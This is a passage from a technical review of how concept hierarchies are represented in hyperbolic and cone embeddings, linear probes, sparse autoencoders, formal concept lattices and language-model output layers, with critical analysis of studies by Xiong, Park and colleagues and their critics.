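The dimensions of the two methods are not equivalent, because a 128-dimensional subspace embedding has 128 × 128 = 16,384 trained numbers per noun, while a cone has 10. Moreira and colleagues could compress their subspace embeddings about fourfold with little loss, but the result is still much larger than a cone.

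The 0% column is the most informative about transitivity. No model scores above 54 there, although chaining the direct links, without any geometry, would get every test pair right. If training had satisfied every direct link exactly, the order embeddings and cones would have accepted every true test pair by transitivity. So either training left some links violated, or the regions grew so large that they also contained many false pairs. In practice, these models needed training examples of distant pairs to predict others well.

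The table also doesn't prove that hyperbolic space itself is responsible for the cones' lead. Ganea and colleagues built cones in flat space too, which scored 81.6 in 10 dimensions with half the distant pairs, against 94.4 for hyperbolic cones in their own run. But flat cones that started from positions learned in hyperbolic space performed about as well as the hyperbolic cones.

### Light cones

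Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, fitted 82,115 WordNet nouns perfectly in three dimensions, two of space and one of time. Their rule comes from relativity, in which an event can influence only those later events that light could reach. Child A must come later than parent B by at least the distance between them:

$$t_A - t_B \ge \lVert x_A - x_B \rVert.$$

This rule is transitive. If A is under B and B is under C, then A is under C, because the time gaps add up and the direct distance from A to C is no longer than the other two distances combined. The algorithm starts with random positions and all times at zero, then moves children to later times until no true pair breaks the rule.

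But this does not keep unrelated concepts out of each other's cones. Anabalón and colleagues give an example in which one event lies in the future of another that is not its ancestor. They therefore recover the hierarchy by taking the nearest event in a concept's past as its parent, then repeating the step from that parent. In batches of 10,000 nouns, about 90% of the chains were correct at first. The program then compared the results with WordNet and moved misplaced children until all of them matched. Containment is necessary for parenthood in this space but not sufficient, so a test that checked only containment would accept false parents.

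The perfect score also measures only how well the embedding stores pairs it was trained on, because no pairs were held out to test prediction. Each noun kept only one chain of ancestors, so Anabalón and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not directly comparable with earlier ones. They did handle a child with two parents among WordNet's mammals by placing the parents almost on top of each other and adding a rule for such cases.

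### Models of images and text

Some researchers have built the same geometry into models that process images and text. They usually start from CLIP, a model that gives an image and its caption similar vectors. *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations* (Desai, Nickel and colleagues, 2023) introduced MERU, a hyperbolic counterpart to CLIP trained on 12 million image–caption pairs. MERU treats a caption as the parent of its image, since "a dog" covers every picture of a dog, and penalises images that fall outside their caption's cone. HyCoCLIP added parts of images and the phrases that describe them. *PHyCLIP* (2025) combines several hyperbolic spaces, with cones in each. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the geometry of such pretrained models to supply a concept hierarchy for interpretability.

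It is doubtful that these models learned an order among concepts. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, examined released versions of MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. In all three, the half-angle of a cone is $\arcsin(0.2/u)$, where $u$ is the vector's length multiplied by the square root of the curvature's magnitude. Once $u$ falls to 0.2, the cone reaches its maximum width and covers half of all directions. The average $u$ in the HyCoCLIP models was between 0.10 and 0.20. An image can easily lie inside such a wide cone even if the model has learned no order. At these values the space is also nearly flat, with distortion of at most 2.2%.

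The penalty encourages wide cones. The models learn their curvature during training, and lowering it widens all the cones at once, which reduces the penalty without ordering the concepts. Kim and colleagues found that curvature fell even without the penalty, but fell faster with it.

They then tested whether narrower concepts have longer vectors than their parents, using 100 pairs that each matched an image class with a broader class. In the released base-size models, the narrower concept had the longer vector no more often in true pairs than in randomly re-matched ones. This comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 13.5 percentage points, so a weaker order could exist, and a separate test found a small difference in length between levels in MERU. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. When Kim and colleagues let HyCoCLIP's curvature fall to about a tenth of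 its usual minimum, its image and caption retrieval improved slightly.

*Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different rule in its model, AURORA. A child must be further from the origin than its parent by at least $\theta/\beta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them and $\beta$ is a fixed constant. This is the light-cone rule with distance from the origin in place of time and angle in place of distance, and it is transitive for the same reason. A parent can no longer widen its cone by moving towards the origin. AURORA also trains on mismatched pairs, so that the caption "apple" does not cover a picture of a rocket. It classified 41.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on those classes, compared with 36.4% for HyCoCLIP. Kim and colleagues' results show why higher accuracy is weak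 evidence of a learned order, and their audit came before AURORA, so it did not test the model.

### An order of safe and unsafe content

In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) used cones to order CLIP's embeddings by safety. They trained their model, HySAC, on 165,000 sets, each with a safe image and caption and an unsafe image and caption. Training places safe captions nearest the origin, followed by safe images, unsafe captions and unsafe images, and penalises each item that lies outside the cone of the item before it in this order.

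If this order meant subsumption, every unsafe image would be a kind of safe image. Poppi and colleagues justify the order by treating unsafe items as specific cases or modified versions of their safe counterparts. The order is useful for moving between an unsafe item and its safe counterpart, but it isn't a taxonomy of harm. The data cover 20 unsafe categories, and HySAC's training doesn't order them, so theft is listed beside illegal activity, not under it.

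Moving an unsafe query towards the origin makes HySAC return safer results. Given an unsafe caption and a mix of safe and unsafe images, HySAC ranked the matching safe image first 30.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP, an earlier model trained to forget unsafe content. Without the penalty that places unsafe captions under safe images, HySAC's rate was 1.4%, so the imposed order does affect which images it retrieves.

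Distance from the origin also detects unsafe images, though unevenly. It caught 99.5% of the images in a nudity-only set. On a mixed set, it missed 6.8% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 16.5% of safe ones, about twice the false-alarm rate of the next-worst classifier. Poppi and colleagues show that the four kinds of content lie at different typical distances, which is weaker than showing that each item lies inside the right cone. HySAC, which Kim and colleagues did not audit, uses the same cone formula as MERU.

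### From trained spaces to ordinary models

The WordNet experiments in this section give each noun its own set of numbers and adjust those numbers directly to fit WordNet's links, without using a language model's activations. Their success shows that a space can hold a hierarchy when it is trained to. They don't test whether an ordinary model, trained to predict text without any penalty for broken containment, arranges its activations that way.

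A researcher could train a map from a model's activations into boxes or cones, then test whether it places concepts it has never seen under the right parents. The result would be evidence about the activations only if the map did this better than one trained on scrambled labels. Fitting the training hierarchy would not be enough, because a flexible map could memorise that hierarchy and might fit a scrambled one just as well. Three numbers per noun were enough to store 82,115 chains of ancestors.

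## When linear concept detectors can nest

Most detectors that developers fit to ordinary language models are linear probes, each of which fires in one half-space of the activation space. For a "harmful" probe to cover fraud, it must fire wherever a "fraud" probe fires, so the "fraud" half-space must lie inside the "harmful" one. This almost never happens over the whole activation space.

### The whole activation space

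Suppose the child probe fires when $w_c \cdot a > t_c$ and the parent probe fires when $w_p \cdot a > t_p$, where neither direction is zero. The child's half-space lies inside the parent's exactly when

$$w_p = \lambda w_c \ \text{ for some } \lambda > 0, \quad \text{and} \quad t_p \le \lambda t_c.$$

The directions must be parallel and point the same way, and the parent's threshold must be no higher than the child's once both are on the same scale. The proof, which follows notes on an assignment in the University of Waterloo's *Nonlinear Optimization* (2011) course, looks for a way to move that changes the parent's score but not the child's. If $w_p$ is not a multiple of $w_c$, subtracting the part of $w_p$ that lies along $w_c$ leaves

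$$d = w_p - \frac{w_p \cdot w_c}{w_c \cdot w_c}\, w_c.$$

This vector is nonzero and perpendicular to $w_c$, and $w_p \cdot d = \lVert d \rVert^2$. Subtracting larger and larger multiples of $d$ from any activation on which the child fires leaves the child's score unchanged, so the child keeps firing, while the parent's score eventually falls below any threshold. If the two directions are opposite, moving deeper into the child's half-space also pushes the parent's score below any threshold. If they point the same way, whether the detectors nest depends only on their thresholds.

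Probes trained on different examples almost never have exactly parallel directions. Even two probes for the same concept would fail this test if they were trained on different samples of text, so failing it is not evidence that a hierarchy is missing.

Parallel probes can represent a chain of concepts, such as "warm", "hot" and "scorching", but not a tree with separate siblings. If the half-spaces for fraud and violence both lie inside the one for "harmful", their directions are positive multiples of the harmful direction, and so of each other. The half-space with the lower threshold then contains the other, which would make all fraud violent or all violence fraudulent.

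The angle between two probes affects how far away the counterexamples are. Suppose both directions have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$. Let $d$ be the part of the parent's direction that is perpendicular to the child's. An activation that exceeds the parent's threshold by $m$ must move $m/\sin\theta$ along $-d$ before the parent stops firing. This distance is $1.4m$ at 45 degrees and $11.5m$ at 5 degrees. When the probes are nearly parallel, the network may never produce an activation that far out.

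### Containment among the activations that occur

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, both between 0 and 1, so that they all lie in the unit square. The child probe fires when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$ and the parent probe fires when $x_1 \ge 0.5$. Their directions are 45 degrees apart, but the child never fires without the parent, because $x_2$ is at most 1:

$$x_1 \ge 1.5 - x_2 \ge 0.5.$$

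At the point (0, 2), which is outside the square, the child fires because the sum is 2, but the parent does not because $x_1$ is 0.

The missing condition is the top edge of the square, $-x_2 \ge -1$. Adding it to the child's inequality gives exactly the parent's inequality. A form of Farkas' lemma generalises this. A non-empty region with finitely many flat sides lies inside a half-space exactly when some weighted sum of the region's inequalities, with no negative weights, gives the half-space's inequality or a stricter one. Solvers can search for such a sum, and finding one proves that a containment rule holds over the chosen region.

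On the square, a parent can also have two disjoint children. A second child that fires when $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.6$ lies inside the parent because $x_2$ is at least 0. The two children never fire together, since adding their inequalities gives $2x_1 \ge 2.1$, which no point in the square satisfies. The three probes form a tree, which half-spaces cannot do on the whole plane.

Containment in the square also depends on the thresholds. If the parent's threshold rises to 0.6, only the child fires at (0.5, 1). If it falls to 0, the parent fires on the whole square and contains every possible child, so tests need unrelated categories for comparison.

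A finding that one probe covers another therefore applies only to particular activations, and it may not hold when those change. For example, both the first child and the parent fire at (0.6, 0.95). Steering the model by adding (−0.3, 0.3) moves the activation to (0.3, 1.25), where the child still fires but the parent does not. A developer who finds that a "harmful" probe covers fraud on ordinary requests would need to repeat the test on a steered model, after further training, and on prompts written to evade the monitor.

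The same limit applies to some sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that each feature is active on a half-space in an SAE that uses ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. Activation implication between two such features can hold on every activation the model produces, but it cannot hold across the whole activation space unless their encoder directions are parallel.

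### Several half-spaces for one concept

Several half-spaces together can separate more concepts than one can. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single half-space can separate a concept from everything else only if the convex hull of its members, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them, does not overlap the convex hull of the non-members. If a concept is defined by several half-spaces and an activation must lie in all of them, the two hulls can overlap as long as the members' hull contains no non-members.

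In a test on artificial data, the best single ReLU feature for a cluster surrounded by others had an F1 score of 0.405, while seven features together reached 0.887. On photographs of tench, a fish, five features raised the score from 0.446 to 0.768. Combining features does not work for every child concept. If other kinds of fraud lie among the phishing requests, no number of half-spaces will separate phishing from the rest of its parent concept.

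Intersections can also nest over the whole space without parallel directions. In the earlier toy model of harm and deceit, the fraud region lies inside the harmful region because every point in it must meet the condition for harm as well as another condition. Xiong builds a general account of concepts on this idea, using a branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis.

### Formal concept analysis

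Formal concept analysis starts from a table that marks which objects have which attributes. An example with animals that Xiong uses could begin like this:

| | Flies | Hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | × | |
| Eagle | × | × |
| Wolf | | × |

For a set of objects $A$, let $A'$ be the set of attributes they all share. For a set of attributes $B$, let $B'$ be the set of objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ with $A' = B$ and $B' = A$, so the objects and attributes determine each other. This applies the old distinction between extension and intension to a finite table of objects and their attributes.

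The table has four formal concepts: the fliers (dove and eagle), the hunters (eagle and wolf), the flying hunters (eagle alone), and all three animals, which share no attribute. The dove alone is not a formal concept, because its only attribute is flying and the eagle flies too.

One formal concept falls under another if all its objects also belong to the other. Any two formal concepts have a meet, the broadest concept that falls under both, and a join, the narrowest concept that covers both. The meet of the fliers and the hunters is the eagle, and their join is all three animals. An order in which every pair has a meet and a join is called a lattice. Unlike in a tree, a concept in a lattice can have several parents, as the eagle does here.

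### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

Xiong's Lattice Representation Hypothesis is that language models organise concepts in such a lattice. Xiong fills in the table by counting a noun as having an attribute if the noun's vector lies inside that attribute's half-space. *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong, 2025) had already applied formal concept analysis to masked language models, which predict hidden words in a text.

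Xiong tested the hypothesis on nouns from five parts of WordNet. WordNet does not list attributes, so Xiong used GPT-4o to generate attributes such as "can fly" and "has fur" and label which nouns have them. The vector for a noun is the average of the last layer's activations over its synonyms, such as "alsatian" for "German shepherd".

Xiong then fitted a direction for each attribute by linear discriminant analysis:

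$$\ell = (\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average vectors of the nouns with and without the attribute, $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the two groups' covariance matrices, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives less weight to the difference in means along directions in which the vectors vary a lot. This correction is related to the whitening that Park and colleagues use. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average projections.

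Xiong tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on two tasks. One was to recover which nouns have which attributes, and the other was to say whether one noun falls under another in WordNet. The linear method competed with a random baseline and with a simpler method based on averages. These are the F1 scores for Llama, in percent:

| Domain | Nouns | Attributes | Attributes: averages | Attributes: linear | Subsumption: random | Subsumption: averages | Subsumption: linear |
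|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 63.7 | 82.5 | 47.3 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 63.3 | 82.4 | 47.6 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 33.3 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 49.8 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

Gemma scored similarly on subsumption, from 65.6 to 75.6, and Mistral scored lower, from 57.1 to 72.1. For Mistral on plants, the linear method scored 57.1 and the averages scored 60.5, although Xiong writes that the linear method consistently beat both baselines. Among Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did slightly better on animals, plants and food, and much better on events and cognition. Harm categories are probably closer to events than to animals, so the lower scores may be more relevant to safety.

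### Any table yields a lattice

Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always produce a lattice. The theorem holds for any table of objects and attributes, even one filled in at random, so it is not evidence about language models. In the appendix, Xiong calls it "a standard FCA result" once the table is fixed.

Even a random table can produce a very rich lattice. Suppose coin flips filled a table as large as the one for animals, with 7,342 nouns and 100 attributes. About 14 nouns would share any given nine attributes, and those 14 would seldom all share a tenth. Most of the 1.9 trillion possible sets of nine attributes would therefore define distinct formal concepts. More generally, Sakurai (2021) proves in *On formal concepts of random formal contexts* that the average number of formal concepts in large enough random tables exceeds $n^{\log n}$, where $n$ counts objects and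 attributes together. *Formal Context Generation using Dirichlet Distributions* (2018) proposes comparing real tables with randomly generated ones, and develops a more realistic way to generate them than flipping coins.

Geometry can also produce a hierarchy unrelated to meaning. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on partly overlapping clusters of points in a plane, with labels that contained no parent–child relations. For each cluster, they took the region where all the features that fire on the whole cluster are active. The regions of inner clusters covered 92 to 95% of their outer neighbours, compared with 70 to 73% in the other direction, so the inner clusters looked like parents. One likely reason is that half-spaces are unbounded, so a half-space that contains a cluster near the centre often contains whatever lies further out in the same direction.

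The evidence for Xiong's hypothesis is therefore the match with WordNet. The subsumption scores are well above the random baseline in nearly every case, but the averages already account for a good part of the gain. For Llama on animals, they raise the score from 47 to 67, and the fitted directions add another 10 points.

GPT-4o, which supplied the labels, can presumably classify a robin as a bird, and may have given robins the usual attributes of birds for that reason. Directions fitted to those labels could then reproduce some of GPT-4o's hierarchy in the test. Scoring GPT-4o's table of labels against WordNet, without any activations, would show how much of the hierarchy the labels already contain.

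It would also help if Xiong ran a shuffled control, scrambling each attribute's labels among the nouns, refitting the directions and repeating the subsumption test. This matters especially for events, where there are 1,009 nouns in spaces of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. When there are more dimensions than points, some half-space almost always fits any labelling of the points, even a random one, so showing that an attribute is linear requires testing it on nouns left out of the fitting.

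### The soft inclusion score

Xiong does not test whether one region lies strictly inside another. Each concept instead gets a profile $\pi$, a list of its average projections on the attribute directions, scaled so that the whole list has length 1. The degree to which A falls under B is

$$\mathrm{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}.$$

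Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns A's projection on attribute $m$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\phi(x) = \log(1+e^x)$ gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B. A is meant to score highly if it has the attributes that matter for B.

Every concept falls under itself, so its score with itself should be 1. For the profile (0.8, 0.6, 0), the weights are 1.171, 1.037 and 0.693, and the values of $\sigma$ are 0.690, 0.646 and 0.5. The score is

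$$\frac{1.171 \times 0.690 + 1.037 \times 0.646 + 0.693 \times 0.5}{1.171 + 1.037 + 0.693} \approx 0.63.$$

The range is narrow, as comparing this profile with two others shows. Let the child be (0.8, 0.6, 0), a parent with only the first attribute be (1, 0, 0), and an unrelated concept be (0, 0, 1).

| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Child under itself | 0.63 |
| Child under parent | 0.63 |
| Parent under child | 0.59 |
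| Child under unrelated concept | 0.59 |

The score indicates the correct direction, but a concept that shares no attributes with the child scores only 0.04 lower than the child's true parent. With 100 attributes, as in the animal data, the entries of a profile are typically about 0.1 in size, and all scores fall between about 0.47 and 0.53. A score of 0.52 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of unrelated and reversed pairs.

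For profiles with many small entries, the formula is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\left(\bar{\pi}_A + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\pi_A, \pi_B)}{2\log 2}\right),$$

where $\bar{\pi}_A$ is the average entry in A's profile and cov is the covariance between the two profiles. The covariance is symmetric, like cosine similarity, so the direction comes almost entirely from the averages. Whichever concept has the higher average entry counts as the child. This often gives the right answer, because a child has all of its parent's attributes and more, but it would give the same answer if the child's attributes were the wrong ones. To separate knowledge of the hierarchy from similarity and long attribute lists, the false pairs would have to include reversed pairs and unrelated concepts with equally long lists. Xiong's paper does not describe how the false pairs were chosen, or which cutoff turned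 the scores into yes-or-no answers.

### Meet and join in practice

Xiong defines the lattice so that a meet has all the attributes of both concepts, but the formulas for the soft meet and join are the reverse of this definition. They take the smaller of the two profile entries for the meet and the larger for the join. The meet of "flies", with profile (1, 0), and "hunts", with profile (0, 1), should be strong on both attributes, like the eagle, but the meet formula gives (0, 0) and the join formula gives (1, 1).

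Xiong's examples are mixed. The join of dog and wolf returns suitable general terms such as "canine", "predator" and "mammal", but also "pet", which does not fit wolves. The meet of horse and zebra returns "horse", "pony", "stallion", "mare" and other words for horses. None of these words refers to zebras, so the list is not an intersection of the two concepts.

In a larger test, Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts per domain that had both a shared ancestor and a shared descendant, and ranked candidates for the meet and the join. The lattice method ranked the correct answers higher than the random and averaging baselines. But WordNet is nearly a tree, with 7,473 parent links for 7,342 nouns in the animal data. In a tree, two concepts share a descendant only when one of them falls under the other. Most of the sampled pairs were therefore probably nested, such as "bird" and "animal", for which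 the correct join is the broader of the two. Such pairs hardly test whether a model can combine two independent concepts.

### A test with exactly nested labels

Spelling provides a reference hierarchy without any of WordNet's ambiguities, because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". Zhang and colleagues used this hierarchy and 168,964 tokens to test 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each label, they chose the SAE feature that fired on the fewest tokens while covering at least 70% of the label's tokens, then compared the features for parent and child labels.

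Of 58,104 nested pairs of labels, only 0.8% had features that were strictly nested in the same way. In 39% of pairs, both labels had the same region, as with "wa" and "w", and in 29% the child's region did not lie inside the parent's. The SAEs did better under a looser criterion, with 78 to 98% of children lying in their parent's region.

Much of the mismatch arose because the SAE features grouped tokens by a slightly different concept from the one in the labels. A feature matched to a letter often fired on tokens with that letter anywhere near the start, so "tw" belonged to the regions for both "t" and "w". The "w" region was smaller, and "tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t".

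Starting from the features instead of the labels gave a better match. Zhang and colleagues paired each feature with the smallest other feature that covered at least 70% of its tokens. When the broader feature was fairly specific, firing on under 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs correctly placed a narrower concept under a broader one, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. However, 87% of the features had only a less specific feature above them. Some familiar hierarchies were also missing. The weekdays had their own features, but these mostly lay outside the region for "time".

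## The orthogonality test on a model's output layer

Sibling neutrality requires that steering a model toward "animal" not change the odds of mammal words relative to bird words. Park and colleagues prove that the vectors for a parent concept and its child must form a particular right angle if a model meets this requirement exactly, and they look for that angle in two language models. They test the output layer, where a short formula gives a vector's effect on the next word.

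### Output vectors and whitening

A language model's last step turns one vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. That vector, $\lambda(x)$, is the last layer's activation at the end of the text $x$. Each token $y$ also has a fixed output vector $\gamma(y)$, which is a row of the model's unembedding matrix. In Gemma 2B, this matrix has about 256,000 rows of 2,048 numbers each. The probability that $y$ comes next is

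$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}.$$

Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the normalizing sum, so the log-odds of $y_1$ over $y_0$ are $\lambda(x)\cdot(\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0))$. Adding a vector $v$ to $\lambda(x)$ changes the log-odds by $v\cdot(\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0))$ for any text $x$.

Angles between output vectors mean little by themselves. Stretching all the output vectors along one coordinate and shrinking the text vectors along it by the same factor leaves every probability as it was, but changes the angles. Anyone who wants to interpret an angle therefore has to choose a version of the space first. Park and colleagues choose the one that whitening produces:

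$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y)-\mathrm{E}[\gamma]).$$

Whitening subtracts the average output vector from each token's vector and rescales the results so that they vary equally in every direction. Suppose output vectors vary ten times as much along the first coordinate as along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent method that leaves the vectors unchanged and corrects the dot product for their covariance.

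This choice comes from earlier work by three of the same authors, who looked for a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For example, a writer can change "king" to "queen" or to the French "roi", and neither change restricts the other. In such a geometry, the same vector steers a model toward a concept and separates the concept's words from other words. They use whitening to estimate this geometry.

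### From neutral steering to a right angle

Suppose a vector $v$ steers toward "animal" and is perfectly neutral among animals. Adding it changes the log-odds of "dog" over "eagle" by $v\cdot g(\text{dog}) - v\cdot g(\text{eagle})$. If the two dot products were 5 and 4, the odds of "dog" over "eagle" would rise by a factor of $e$, so neutrality requires them to be equal. The same argument applies to any two animal tokens, and to any two tokens that are not animals. With a suitable choice of origin,

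$$v\cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal token,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In this ideal case, "cat" and "dog" count equally as animals. Park and colleagues also set the length of $v$ so that $\lVert v\rVert^2 = b$. The ratio $v\cdot g(y)/\lVert v\rVert^2$ is then a membership score, equal to 1 for every animal token and 0 for every other token.

Since all animal tokens have the same dot product with the animal vector, that vector is perpendicular to the difference between any two of them. Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector leaves a vector that contrasts mammals with other animals. If the geometry is the right one, this contrast consists of differences between animal tokens, so the animal vector is perpendicular to it too:

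$$v_{\text{animal}}\cdot(v_{\text{mammal}}-v_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The last step depends on steering vectors and word-separating vectors being the same, which whitening only approximates in a real model.

The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular part. The dog vector adds a further part, and Park and colleagues prove that it is perpendicular to the previous ones:

$$v_{\text{dog}} = v_{\text{animal}} + (v_{\text{mammal}}-v_{\text{animal}}) + (v_{\text{dog}}-v_{\text{mammal}}).$$

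The squared lengths of the parts add up by Pythagoras' theorem, so a narrower concept has a longer vector. The difference between two siblings, such as bird minus mammal, is also perpendicular to both the animal vector and the difference between animal and plant.

### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses, and capitalized and lower-case versions to the list of words below each WordNet synset. They kept synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb synsets. They used 70% of each list to estimate the concept's vector and held out the other 30%.

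Their estimator is a form of linear discriminant analysis, the method Xiong later used for attributes. With $g_w$ standing for the whitened vector of a random word from concept $w$, the direction is

$$\tilde{g}_w \propto \mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{-1}\,\mathrm{E}[g_w].$$

Along this direction the concept's words lie far from the origin on average but close to one another. The covariance has to be smoothed because the space has more dimensions than the concept has words. Park and colleagues then set the vector's length so that the words used for estimation have an average membership score of exactly 1, so only the held-out words provide a test.

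The held-out words also scored close to 1 on average for most noun synsets, and random words scored close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the held-out words scored close to 0 too. So part of a category's word list is enough to find a direction that picks out the rest, and the result depends on which vector belongs to which word. Results were similar for verbs in Gemma and nouns in Llama 3 8B.

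The task is easier than it sounds, though. The lists contain several forms of the same word, so "dog" can be in the estimation sample and "Dogs" among the held-out words. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would make the test stricter. The negative examples are random words from the whole vocabulary, so a mammal vector that gave birds a score of 0.5 could pass, even though a test of subsumption needs to check that the vector separates mammals from birds.

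Park and colleagues also calculated how steering between two concepts with a vector of length 1 changes the log-odds for pairs of tokens. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change over all pairs, both for pairs that should shift and for pairs that should not.

| Steering | Should shift | Should not shift |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | Plant to animal: 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
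| Fluid to solid | Fluid to solid: 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | Scientist to contestant: 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, while the odds of reptile words over mammal words barely change on average. For individual pairs one standard deviation above that average, the reptile word becomes 3.2 times likelier relative to the mammal word, and for pairs one standard deviation below, it becomes 3.6 times less likely. For comparison, after whitening, any vector of length 1 shifts randomly chosen pairs of tokens with a standard deviation of 1.41. The animal direction therefore scatters mammal–reptile pairs almost as much as an arbitrary direction scatters arbitrary pairs. The proof requires neutrality for every pair, but in Gemma it holds only on average.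 Park and colleagues expected a trained model to be only approximately neutral, with a spread that is small compared with $b$.

The calculation has two limitations. The vectors came from the full word lists, so the pairs in the table include the words that the estimator had already pulled together. The change in log-odds does not depend on the text, so the figures are dot products between stored vectors and do not show how steering changes generated text.

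*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, questions whether any fixed geometry is enough. The effect of a step depends on which tokens are currently likely, whereas whitening counts every token equally. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B from plain verbs such as "maintain" toward forms such as "maintains" by adding a probe's direction, unrelated tokens such as "to" gained a lot of probability along the way. Their alternative moves the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities, along the probe's direction. They prove that this changes the model's distribution over tokens as little as possible for a given change in the probe's score.

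The test for a right angle uses the cosine between $v_{\text{parent}}$ and $v_{\text{child}}-v_{\text{parent}}$. This cosine was close to 0 across the noun and verb hierarchies in Gemma and the noun hierarchy in Llama. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's output vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

### An invented hierarchy passes too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening a space with so many dimensions makes almost all vectors nearly perpendicular. They ran the same analysis on categories of random words and on emotions with opposite meanings, and found the same geometry. They also found it after replacing the trained unembedding matrix with an untrained one.

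They explain the problem with a language of six tokens, $a$ to $f$, whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Whitening can achieve this when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. The tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ are "bleggs" and the other three are "rubes". Among the bleggs, $a$ is a "lant", $b$ is a "nant" and $c$ is a "blip". None of these words means anything. If each concept's vector is the average of its tokens, then

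$$v_{\text{blegg}} = \frac{a+b+c}{3}, \qquad v_{\text{lant}} - v_{\text{blegg}} = a - \frac{a+b+c}{3} = \frac{2a-b-c}{3},$$

and the dot product of the two is $(2-1-1)/9 = 0$. The lant vector is the blegg vector plus a perpendicular part, as the theorem requires. Membership scores are perfect too, at 1 for each blegg and 0 for each rube.

The example works only if the token vectors are averaged. Golechha and colleagues instead add them, so that $v_{\text{blegg}} = a+b+c$. The dot product of $v_{\text{blegg}}$ with $v_{\text{lant}}-v_{\text{blegg}}$ is then $1-3=-2$, so the parent–child condition fails, though the contrast between lants and nants is still perpendicular to the blegg vector. The sum also breaks the rule for a vector's length, because its dot product with each blegg is 1 while its squared length is 3. Averaging fixes both problems, and the objection still holds.

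The right angle appears for categories of any size. If a parent category has $N$ perpendicular token vectors of length 1 and the child has $n$ of them, the parent's average $p$ and the child's average $c$ satisfy $p\cdot p = 1/N$ and $p\cdot c = 1/N$, so $p\cdot(c-p)=0$. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of about ±0.02, which is close enough to perpendicular for the right angle to appear.

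Invented hierarchies pass because the child's words are also among the parent's words, as in every hierarchy of word lists. A large number of dimensions is not enough to pass the test. If $p$ and $c$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, $p\cdot c$ is about 0 and $p\cdot(c-p)$ is about $-\lVert p\rVert^2$, so the cosine between $p$ and $c-p$ is about −0.71.

The result for opposite emotions is less damaging. The theory predicts that words outside a category score 0 on its vector, so joy words should score 0 for sadness, just as bird words should score 0 for "mammal". But this means a right angle cannot distinguish opposite concepts from unrelated ones.

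Park and colleagues also report that sibling concepts form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three concepts and a tetrahedron for four. This is very weak evidence of structure, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line. Golechha and colleagues found the same shapes for random categories.

### Sampling each concept's words separately

The ICLR 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper includes two controls relevant to the objection. One replaces each concept's parent with a random concept, which moves the cosine far from 0. This shows that not every pair of vectors passes the test, but it does not rule out an effect of the word lists, because unrelated vectors fail anyway.

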